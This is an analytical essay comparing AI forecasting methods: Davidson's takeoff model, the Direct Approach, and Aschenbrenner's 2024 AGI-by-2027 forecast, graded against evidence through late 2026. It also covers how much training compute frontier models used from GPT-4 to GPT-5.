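The author expected that by the end of 2026 AI would automate at least 20% of research tasks and write strong first drafts of academic papers and financial models, which people would refine. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. This doesn't refute the prediction, because a draft can be useful before it is good enough to publish, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against Epoch AI's standard.

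The test does count heavily against the most aggressive scenario, in which AI could do every cognitive task by the end of 2026. Progress had already fallen behind that scenario, in which models would nearly solve the first three levels of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by about the end of 2025. OpenAI reported a score of about 40% that December.

### Objections to the takeoff model

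One critic found that raising the model's compute requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP, while keeping the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10^32, brings the wake-up forward by about two and a half years. The code stretches the spacing of the easier tasks along with the gap above 20%. The compute needed for 5% of tasks therefore falls from about 4 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, even though nothing about those tasks has changed.

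Davidson answered that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably more bunched below it too. That is a reasonable default, but not for someone who raises the top requirement because the hardest jobs need a different kind of training. People can also check the early dates first.

The same critic objected to Davidson's claim that, for a given AGI requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. In the model, this follows because a wider gap lets weaker AI start helping sooner. In reality, whatever slows takeoff, such as the difficulty of fitting AI into existing jobs, may also make AI less useful in research and delay AGI. The claim holds only if the causes of a slower takeoff are separate from those that limit AI's usefulness in research, and the model can't show that they are.

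Another reviewer thought Davidson had underestimated how much effort researchers waste when many of them work at once. A larger penalty for this moved the date from 2040 to 2045. A commenter replied that the change added only two or three years under other settings, and that using AI to make each researcher faster isn't the same as adding more researchers. The reviewer also complained that the model ignores data. This objection is harder to answer, since Davidson himself listed the omission as a limitation and developers have since gained a lot from better data.

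The feedback from automation to research is the easiest part of Davidson's model to refute. If AI could do 40% of the tasks in AI research and developers used it for them, research should go at least 1.7 times as fast. A much smaller speedup would mean that computing power for experiments, or some other bottleneck, matters more than he assumed. His compute thresholds would be wrong if an AI trained with well over 10^32 effective FLOP still couldn't automate a fifth of cognitive work, but that result could still be disputed because algorithmic progress is uncertain.

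### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, started from an idea close to the Turing test. If an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from real ones, however carefully the expert looks, the model must be about as competent as the scientists. But a system can be competent without imitating people, as when a program plays brilliant Go in a style no person would use. The method therefore gives an upper limit on the computation needed for that competence, and a system that imitates people less closely might need far less.

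Barnett and Besiroglu calculated how long a text has to be before a judge can identify its source. In the scaling law from Hoffmann's group, the difference between a model's loss L and the floor E measures how much evidence each token of text gives, on average, about whether a person or the model wrote it. An ideal judge who starts at even odds multiplies the likelihood ratios, as in the example of Ruth and Omar, and stops at a chosen level of confidence γ. People need more text than an ideal judge by a "slowdown factor", s. The average number of tokens needed is then:

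k ≈ s × (2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / (L − E), where L − E = A/N^α + B/D^β

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses central values of A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and a median slowdown of 53. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, L − E is 0.063 + 0.163 = 0.226. The part that depends on γ is 1.76 for 90% confidence, so an ideal judge would need about 1.76 / 0.226, or eight, tokens to recognise Chinchilla's writing. With the slowdown of 53, a human expert would need about 410 tokens, or roughly 300 words.

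An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. For a model to stay undetected over that length, L − E has to fall to 0.017. Ten times more compute cuts L − E by about 30%, so training would take about 9 × 10^30 FLOP and about 4 × 10^16 tokens, far more text than the public internet holds.

The result depends heavily on the slowdown factor, which came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. The table uses the poll's median and its 15th and 85th percentiles.

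| Slowdown factor | Compute needed to pass as human for 5,600 tokens |
|---|---|
| 9.8 | 5 × 10^35 FLOP |
| 53 | 9 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 290 | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

The worse the judges are, the less compute a model needs to fool them. With the highest slowdown, which assumes the worst judges, Grok 4's training run was already large enough to do so.

The necessary length is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's 80% range was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000, nearly four times the length of an average paper. With the median length and median slowdown, the requirement is about 5 × 10^34 FLOP. If the two guesses are independent, the middle 80% of Barnett's results span about 18 orders of magnitude. That isn't much narrower than Cotra's distribution, which he had criticised as uninformative because it spanned more than 20.

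### From an upper limit to a date

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, pointed out that the method produces a conditional forecast of an upper limit, not of when AI will become transformative, and thought Barnett and Besiroglu should have made this clearer. In July 2023 Epoch AI adjusted the interactive model to account for this by reducing every requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths of its original size. This lowers 5 × 10^34 FLOP to about 9 × 10^31, a nearly 600-fold reduction. The fraction has no derivation, but the result is close to Barnett's own estimate in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, which was around 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude.

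The interactive model combined these requirements with trends in spending, chips and algorithms. It gave a 57% probability that enough effective compute would be available by 2030, and a median date of 2029. A reader had reported that the first version, from early 2023, gave a median of about 2041. Between the two versions, Epoch AI changed how it treated the upper limit and revised its estimates of algorithmic progress and investment growth, so modelling choices caused much of the shift. Epoch AI said the output showed what simple extrapolation implies and wasn't its considered view.

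The spending forecast has done well. Epoch AI expected the largest training run of 2023 to cost $61 million and spending to grow roughly threefold a year. That implies a little over $500 million in 2025, which is about what Grok 4 cost to train.

### Objections to the Direct Approach

Barnett replied to his first critics under *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, writing that the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting, but that existing models were probably worse. One critic argued that the floor E depends on the type of model and its training text, not on human ability. Barnett agreed that a model with a short memory might never reach the true entropy of language, but thought E was a fair approximation of it for a flexible enough model. The critic also noted that people are worse than language models at predicting the next token, but this doesn't matter here because the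 judge has to recognise long texts, not predict them.

Others doubted that internet text could show how hard science is to learn, because important papers go beyond anything in the training data and scientists run experiments as well as write. Barnett conceded that he had no scaling law for scientific work and that good reasoning alone might not transform the economy. He was trying to estimate when a model could think reliably over long stretches of text. But the interactive model's dates also depend on the step from reliable thinking to transformative AI, which he left without support.

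One reader put Barnett's central range for the compute requirement, 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, into Davidson's model and got full automation between 2029 and 2044. When the reader doubled the assumed returns to software research to match the observed pace of algorithmic progress, the date range became 2027 to 2033.

The Direct Approach gives an upper limit on the compute needed for transformative AI, so it wouldn't be refuted if such AI arrived with much less. It would be refuted by a model that could pass for a scientist over whole papers but couldn't do research. Barnett and Besiroglu also proposed tests that don't require waiting for more advanced AI. Volunteers could reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, which would measure the slowdown factor and show whether it stays constant across different kinds of text. Researchers could also apply the method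 to chess and Go, where they know how much computation it took to match the best human players. The method would fail if either game had needed more than the calculated upper limit.

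## The 2024 forecast of AGI by 2027

Davidson's model includes a moment when investors "wake up" to AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that this moment had come in 2023. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) forecast AI that could do an AI researcher's job by 2027 and AI smarter than any person by the end of the decade.

His method was simpler than Cotra's or Davidson's. He counted the orders of magnitude of effective compute that developers had gained between GPT-2 and GPT-4, estimated how many more they would gain by the end of 2027, and assumed that a jump of the same size would bring a similar gain in ability. He made no separate estimate of how much computation AGI would require.

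### Counting the orders of magnitude

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner divides progress into three parts. Training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude (3.2x) a year, and better algorithms add about the same. The third part is "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model make better use of what it has learned, such as training it on human feedback, letting it reason in writing before it answers, and giving it tools.

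| Source of gain | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs (best guess 2) |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs (best guess 5) |
| Unhobbling, not in the total | from raw text predictor to chatbot | from chatbot to independent worker |

He described the second period as four years. At one order of magnitude a year, that gives a gain of 10,000x, but his best guess was 100,000x. The difference mostly disappears if the count starts at GPT-4's release in March 2023, 4.75 years before the end of 2027. At the low end of his range, the second jump would be only half to two-thirds as large as the first.

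For algorithms, he relied on studies of image classifiers and language models, and cited falling prices as further evidence. The cost of solving about half of the problems in the MATH benchmark had fallen by "nearly 3 OOMs" (orders of magnitude) in less than two years. He got this figure by multiplying two rough estimates, 20x and 30x, for a total of 600x. He acknowledged that such prices reflect the cost of running a model, which can fall without training becoming cheaper. His range for algorithms was also narrow compared with Ho's later interval of 2x to 50x a year, which would allow 1.4 to 8 orders of magnitude over the same 4.75 years.

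His argument implies a compute requirement, although he didn't name one. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so five more orders of magnitude would be 2 × 10^30 FLOP with the algorithms of GPT-4's time. That is about a fiftieth of Barnett's central estimate of 10^32 and well within the three orders of magnitude Barnett allowed on either side.

The forecast could also fail if developers ran out of text to train on. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, perhaps half of what a large public crawl of the web contains once duplicates are removed. Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall for this reason, but his best guess was that developers would get round the shortage by having models practise on problems and learn from their mistakes.

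He used to think it unreasonable to expect AGI this decade in particular. He changed his mind because developers were scaling up through orders of magnitude much faster than they could sustain. Spending can't keep growing several times faster than the economy, and chip makers can specialise their designs for AI only once. If AGI didn't come during this burst, he thought, it might be a long way off.

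More recent evidence supports the part about spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute can therefore grow faster than the industry's for a few years as they take a larger share. After that, quadrupling their compute every year would require the industry to more than double its spending every year, starting from around $1 trillion.

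### School ages as a measure of ability

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He reasoned that another jump of that size would probably take AI past people with PhDs. He called the analogy "highly imperfect", but his argument that five orders of magnitude would lead to AI able to do research depends mainly on it.

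School ages can't be used to show that two jumps in ability are equal. A child takes about 13 years to get from preschool to the end of high school, and he noted that AI had moved about three times as fast. Taken literally, the comparison implies that four more years at that pace would give AI the abilities of a 30-year-old. But most 30-year-olds can't do AI research, and those who can learned it through years of study and practice.

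The comparison also relies heavily on exams, which suit language models unusually well. GPT-4 beat most high-school students on the SAT, but on its own it solved only about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software-engineering tasks. One reviewer suggested that the high-school label overstated GPT-4's ability at long-term planning by about five orders of magnitude. If so, the whole jump to 2027 would only bring AI's planning up to the level Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 had already reached.

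Under Kaplan's scaling law, using 100,000 times more compute cuts a model's loss by about 44%, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee any particular skill. Aschenbrenner answered that scores on practical tasks also improve steadily when plotted on the right graph. But most of the tasks Lourie's group examined didn't improve smoothly, and choosing the graph after seeing the results gives little help in predicting the next skill.

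### Putting unhobbling on the same scale

Some kinds of unhobbling seem to improve a model as much as additional training compute would. Human raters preferred a small model trained on human feedback to one more than 100 times larger without that training. Having models write out their reasoning improved results on mathematics problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in compute. Aschenbrenner also cited an Epoch AI survey that found typical gains equivalent to a 5x to 30x increase in training compute on many benchmarks.

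Each of these figures holds only for the test that produced it. The small model that raters preferred didn't become as good at mathematics as a model 100 times larger. The techniques also overlap, so multiplying their gains would count some of the improvement twice.

Aschenbrenner admitted that unhobbling was hard to put on the same scale and left it out of his total, though he thought it mattered about as much as compute or algorithms. A June 2025 audit of his forecasts estimated its contribution at 0.2 to 0.9 orders of magnitude a year. Over 4.75 years that adds between 1 and 4, which widens his range of 3 to 6 orders of magnitude to about 4 to 10, with the top a million times the bottom.

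His boldest conversion was from thinking time to training compute. In 2024 a model could usefully write a few hundred tokens of reasoning, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would be like several months of work and would require four more orders of magnitude of test-time compute. Jones had found in 2021 that, in the board game Hex, 1.2 extra orders of magnitude of compute during play could replace one in training. At that rate, four extra orders of magnitude of test-time compute would replace 3.3 of training compute, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

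Hex is a poor guide to research because a program playing Hex knows the rules exactly and can try moves with very little computation, while a researcher may need an expensive experiment to find out whether an idea works. But Aschenbrenner was right that developers would soon make long reasoning useful. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, a few months after his forecast. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) counts this among Aschenbrenner's best predictions because no such product existed when he made it.

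### How the dated claims have fared

Two reviews after the June 2025 audit also graded the forecasts, and AI did much of the work on both. For the March 2026 review, the author supplied the prompts and framing, Anthropic's model Claude did the substantive analysis, and Google's Gemini criticised it. Claude also helped substantially with the research and drafting of the June 2026 scorecard, although the scorecard's author took responsibility for the grades. The scorecard drew on the audit and the March review, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

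The 2025 audit, based on public data, found that Aschenbrenner's pace was roughly right, but its figure for algorithms is mistaken. It estimated a total gain of 3.5x to 10x since GPT-4 and spread it over 15 months, which gives 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. By June 2025, 27 months had passed since GPT-4's release. Over that period, the same gain comes to 0.24 to 0.44 orders of magnitude a year, somewhat below Aschenbrenner's 0.5.

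These are his main dated claims, with grades based on the evidence up to December 2026:

| Claim | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces many college graduates | 2025 or 2026 | Right for exams, unsettled for whole jobs |
| The largest cluster has about a million H100-equivalents, draws 1 GW and costs tens of billions of dollars | 2026 | Right for the largest sites |
| The world invests about $500 billion a year in AI | 2026 | Right direction, too low |
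| One big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI | Mid-2026 | Missed |
| A few American labs pull far ahead of open models | About 2026 | Wrong so far |
| AGI | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| The US government starts an AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |

**College graduates.** Aschenbrenner claimed that AI would "outpace many college graduates". The PDF he released in June 2024 omits the word "many", which makes the claim harder to satisfy. A reading group that reviewed the essays a year later judged in its *Retrospective Book Review* that AI had clearly met the claim for homework and exams. The best score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from about 60% when Aschenbrenner wrote the essays to 94% by May 2026, while experts in the relevant fields score about 80%. The 2026 scorecard also lists the claim as on track for office work, citing a score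 of about 83% on a test of professional tasks. A high average on set tasks doesn't show whether a system can do a graduate's job, and Aschenbrenner's wording doesn't make clear whether he meant performance on tasks or in a job.

**The largest clusters.** In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner projected the size of the largest clusters from the growth of training compute. He measured them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

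| Year | Chips forecast | Largest site | Power forecast | Largest site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 GW | about 0.14 GW |
| 2026 | 1 million | about 1.1 million | 1 GW | about 1.04 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | 3.7 million planned | 10 GW | 2.3 GW planned |

The power figure for 2026 comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November and Colossus 2, in Tennessee, second with 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's database lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, which would put it first. Both figures are consistent with the forecast, since about a fifth of these estimates are off by more than a factor of 1.4. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, the New Carlisle site would cost about $46 billion, which also matches the forecast.

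The growth rate matches too. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3x a year, or 0.52 orders of magnitude, almost exactly the half an order of magnitude he forecast. The 2025 auditor thought the largest clusters were falling behind, because the biggest training jobs companies had disclosed used 100,000 to 150,000 chips when the trend implied 300,000. Epoch AI's later data show that New Carlisle reached 300,000 H100-equivalents that same month.

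The auditor, however, counted training runs, while Epoch AI counts buildings. A site can serve many users at once, whereas Aschenbrenner's forecast was for training clusters. A million H100s running at 40% of full speed for three months would do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times Grok 4's training compute. The sites can therefore support training runs of the size he forecast, but there is no public estimate of a run that large. Grok 4 was slightly ahead of his trend in July 2025, having used about 24 times GPT-4's compute.

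His claims for later years look less secure. The largest planned sites would have just over a third of the chips and less than a quarter of the power he forecast for 2028, though developers can build a site in under two years, so larger ones could still appear. He forecast that a cluster in 2030 would draw 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers had doubled each year. If that trend continued, the leading one would need only about 9 gigawatts by 2030.

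He also expected electricity to limit construction more than chips would, and much of that electricity to come from gas. Dubach thinks he was right. Makers of large gas turbines had sold their output through 2027, and Meta had ordered ten gas plants for one data centre.

**Total investment.** Aschenbrenner expected the world to invest about $150 billion in AI in 2024 and $500 billion in 2026, passing $1 trillion a year by 2027. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone made capital investments of $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, and were projected to invest $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026. Arnold (2026), an analyst at BloombergNEF, expected almost $750 billion from the 14 largest data-centre operators. Some of that money goes on ordinary cloud computing and warehouses, but Epoch AI put AI spending alone at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026.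 Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was therefore probably too low, by up to a factor of two.

He was less accurate about growth. He expected investment to double every year, but the four companies' spending grew 84% in 2025 and, on those projections, will grow 45% to 70% in 2026. His forecast was still too low, mainly because his starting figure was too low.

Chip sales have kept pace with his forecast of tens of millions of H100-equivalents in 2026. Companies had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025, probably around 13 million that year, and sales were more than doubling annually. His forecast that AI would use as much power as 5% of US electricity production is harder to check. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database can draw 20.4 gigawatts and usually run at 60% to 80% of capacity, which comes to 2.5% to 3.4% of US production. The database leaves out many smaller sites, so the forecast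 was either about right or somewhat too high.

By early 2024 OpenAI's revenue was doubling every six months. Aschenbrenner extended that trend, assumed that a big technology company would reach $10 billion a year from AI in early 2025, and concluded that it would reach $100 billion by mid-2026. However, a tenfold increase takes 20 months at that rate, so his assumptions imply the autumn of 2026. Microsoft passed $10 billion a year in January 2025, with $13 billion.

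Everyone who graded the claim in 2026 found revenue behind schedule. The March reviewer called it his clearest miss, citing $60 billion as the most generous figure for any company. After a reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad with three months left, the reviewer softened the wording. No company is known to have reached $100 billion by the deadline, so the claim missed.

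Aschenbrenner expected open models, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to download and run, to fall behind as leading companies stopped publishing their methods. He wrote in the chapter on security that a few American labs would be "way ahead", with an advantage worth 10x or 100x in compute, "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets".

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that, on hacking tasks, recent open models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. At Aschenbrenner's rate of one order of magnitude a year, a lag of four to seven months amounts to only about a 2x to 4x advantage in compute. A 10x advantage would require a lag of one year, and a 100x advantage two years.

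The June 2026 scorecard rated this Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, in contrast to the March review. Some readers disagreed, saying that open models were still well behind and that investors were betting heavily on closed ones. His condition about leaks is also a partial defense, because rivals can learn a lot by training on a closed model's answers. But he expected stolen secrets to be the main danger, and Dubach argues that Chinese developers caught up mostly through published research and reverse engineering, which tighter security at American labs wouldn't have stopped.

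### What AGI by 2027 would require

Aschenbrenner defined AGI as a system that "could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer". In the same chapter he wrote that the systems of 2027 would be able to automate basically all remote jobs. The second standard is much higher, since a system might be excellent at machine learning and still make a poor lawyer or manager. He acknowledged that robots might take longer and that laws or custom might slow adoption.

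Even the narrower definition is hard to meet. He described an AI that joins a company, learns how it works as a new employee would, and completes projects lasting weeks on its own. A researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running and recognise when a promising result is wrong. An AI that writes most of a team's code but needs people for those decisions wouldn't qualify, because the definition includes the word "fully". A developer could check by giving AI agents real research projects to do without human help and comparing the results with those of its own staff.

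The June 2026 scorecard left this claim open because its author had seen no AI carry out research independently from start to finish. Epoch AI's November test of six models on Epoch's own work also suggests that models still fell short, but that work is mostly research on AI trends, and models may do better at engineering. The forecast still had a year left.

The forecast will be hard to score even then, because he didn't attach a probability to it. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and also said "We are on course" for it. But he warned that the error bars were large, and said only that the most likely year for AGI should fall late in this decade. Suppose he meant 50%, and a more cautious forecaster had said 10%. If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, the result favours him by 5 to 1, and if it doesn't, the result favours the other forecaster by 1.8 to 1.

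Many researchers expected a far longer wait. A critique in Lawfare cited a survey in which they gave a 50% chance that work like AI research would be automated by 2060, and argued that even a ten-year delay would change which policies make sense. This is a fair objection to the urgency of his proposals, but it is weaker as evidence about the date, since experts had also underestimated AI's progress in the 2022 tournament.

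The government project isn't due until 2027 or 2028 either. In November 2025 President Trump ordered national laboratories to work on AI for science, in language that recalled the Manhattan Project, but by May 2026 the government hadn't merged or taken control of any AI companies.

### Aschenbrenner's investment fund

Aschenbrenner also runs an investment fund, Situational Awareness LP, based on his forecasts. According to Dubach, he has named the technology entrepreneurs Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross as its main early backers. He has described buying Nvidia first, then other chip companies, then power and natural gas. Dubach points out that the policies he recommends would raise the value of many such investments, and that essayists don't have to disclose their holdings as financial analysts normally do. Aschenbrenner did hint at a stake in the essays, where he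 wrote of Nvidia and other chip shares that people who shared his view had "bought much lower than you".

His stake gives him reason both to promote the thesis and to get it right. It doesn't affect the figures for power and spending, which other people collected. The fund can make money on chips and electricity whether or not AGI arrives in 2027, as long as companies keep building. The trade that depends most on AGI is a bet that interest rates after inflation will rise above 10%, as they might if the economy grew extremely fast. By May 2026 the ten-year rate was between 2.0% and 2.4%, compared with about 2% in mid-2024. He had described that bet as a long shot that would cost money while he waited.

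## Larger pretraining runs, 2024 to 2026

Aschenbrenner expected that another jump in effective compute as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would bring a similar gain in ability. A simpler rule of thumb is based only on training compute. Each whole-numbered GPT model used about 100 times as much as the one before and brought a comparable jump in ability. By that rule GPT-5 should have used about 100 times GPT-4's compute, and GPT-6 about 10,000 times.

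The rule is based on only two increases in compute. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. OpenAI chose those increases and could choose differently, so the rule's claim about ability is the one that matters for forecasting. By Kaplan's scaling law, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts a model's loss by about 21%, nearly twice as much as a tenfold increase does, but that doesn't show how much better the model will seem to users.

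### How much compute the models used

Most training compute figures for leading models since GPT-4 are outside estimates, because developers rarely publish their own. When a developer has disclosed enough, Epoch AI calculates the compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Otherwise, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. When Epoch AI tested this last method on known cases, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.

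| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 10^21 | 1/20,000 | Rough |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 1/70 | High |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 | Low precision |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 | Low, from benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 | Low, from benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 | High |
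| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 22 | High |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 | 3 to 24 | Low, estimates conflict |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Still in training when estimated | 5.2 × 10^25 | 2.5 | High, but preliminary |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 7 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 24 | Other estimates run from 10^26 to 10^27 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | unknown | No precise estimate |
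| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 10^27 | about 50 | An outsider's speculation |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 10^27 | about 50 | Rough calculation from the number of chips |

The figure for GPT-4 is fairly reliable, although OpenAI never confirmed it. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP from reports of the model's size and data, and about the same from reports of its chips and running time. tmychow also multiplies GPT-3's compute by 100 as a third check, but that is no use here because it assumes the rule.

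Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of about seven. The benchmark method gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's total. tmychow treats it as known that the model used ten times GPT-4's compute, or about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost $500 million. At the same price per operation, GPT-4.5 would have used a little under 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

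The lowest figure deserves the least weight in a test of scaling because it assumes that GPT-4.5 turned compute into benchmark scores as efficiently as other recent models did. Under that assumption, a very large model with disappointing scores would be mistaken for a smaller one, and the data would not show that it had underperformed.

For the yearly growth in frontier training compute, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. At the central estimate of 5x, a hundredfold step takes almost three years, so a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute was due around the start of 2026. Releasing one every two years would have required tenfold growth each year. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, called that unrealistic in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

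Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4x a year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027. Growth in compute will then slow unless developers add chips faster.

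### GPT-4.5 and its rivals

OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as the next step in scaling up pretraining. If it used ten times GPT-4's compute, its name fits the rule that each full version number represents a hundredfold increase in compute, because a tenfold increase is half of that step on a logarithmic scale.

GPT-4.5 disappointed many users. OpenAI's launch video showed small gains over GPT-4o, and the model did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model about 50 times cheaper. Six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4.5. You believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

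People compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 when it came out, but by 2025 they were comparing GPT-4.5 with the first reasoning models and with versions of GPT-4 that had been improved over two years. Much of the improvement in those two years had come from better training methods, which made it hard to see what GPT-4.5's extra pretraining had added.

tmychow tried to isolate its effect by using Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only versions in eight months of 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. It had little time to improve its methods between releases, so differences in their scores should come mostly from compute. tmychow fitted a curve relating the models' compute to their benchmark scores, then used it to predict the scores of a model with GPT-4.5's compute. GPT-4.5 did as well as the curve predicted, or better.

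The comparison depends on several assumptions:

- GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute. If it used 20 times as much, the curve predicts higher scores, and GPT-4.5 might have fallen short of them.
- The curve continues beyond the data. At 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-4.5 had more than six times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model.
- OpenAI's methods were about as efficient as Meta's. If they were better, GPT-4.5 could have matched the curve even though the extra compute had done less than expected.

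tmychow also tried starting from GPT-4's actual scores and adding the gain that the curve predicted, with an allowance for methods becoming 4x more efficient each year. The result was very similar. But a reader pointed out that post-training had become more effective and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks themselves, so a clean comparison would need the models as they were before post-training, which OpenAI hasn't released.

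Epoch AI's benchmark method, which used only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, gives a less favorable result. GPT-4.5's scores were typical of such a model trained with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used 2.5 × 10^26, it did about as well as an efficient model with a quarter of the compute, though a fourfold difference is within the method's range of error. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that pretraining was still working, but they aren't enough to tell whether GPT-4.5 gained as much as it should have.

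xAI took a larger step. Grok 3, released in the same month as GPT-4.5, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used only about 10% more than Grok 3, so a larger run explains little of any difference between those two. Grok 4 had about 24 times GPT-4's compute, yet according to Transformer, it wasn't clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Andrew Lohn, who had co-written the 2022 brief on the cost of OpenAI's compute trend, thought xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. Some observers suspected that it lacked its rivals' improvements in method.

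Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth didn't clearly beat the best rival models, but it is a weak test of scaling because it used only a few times as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate was 2.5 times as much, and its later essay gives a figure of more than three times.

Grok 4 is evidence against the idea that the largest training run produces the best model. It is much weaker evidence against the scaling law, which compares models built in the same way. If xAI's methods were a few times less efficient than OpenAI's, that could have cancelled out most of xAI's advantage in compute.

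### Why GPT-5 used less

GPT-5 was probably the first whole-numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor. To follow the rule, it would have needed between 10^27 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

At the start of 2025, OpenAI didn't have enough chips for a training run with 100 times GPT-4's compute. Such a run would have occupied about 800,000 H100s for months, and one estimate put OpenAI's total at about 500,000 GPUs. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, but OpenAI also needed chips for its users and its experiments. The source of the estimate thought that using half of OpenAI's GPUs on one run for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible".

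Post-training also offered a cheaper way to improve models. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made additional post-training much more useful. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million and $2 million. The saving varies by benchmark, and the estimate rests on limited data.

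OpenAI could in principle have applied these techniques to GPT-4.5. But experiments on a large model take more time and compute, and OpenAI may not have had enough good post-training data. It was also under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models were better at programming and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5.

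Developing GPT-5 was still expensive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the company probably spent more on experiments even though its final training run was smaller.

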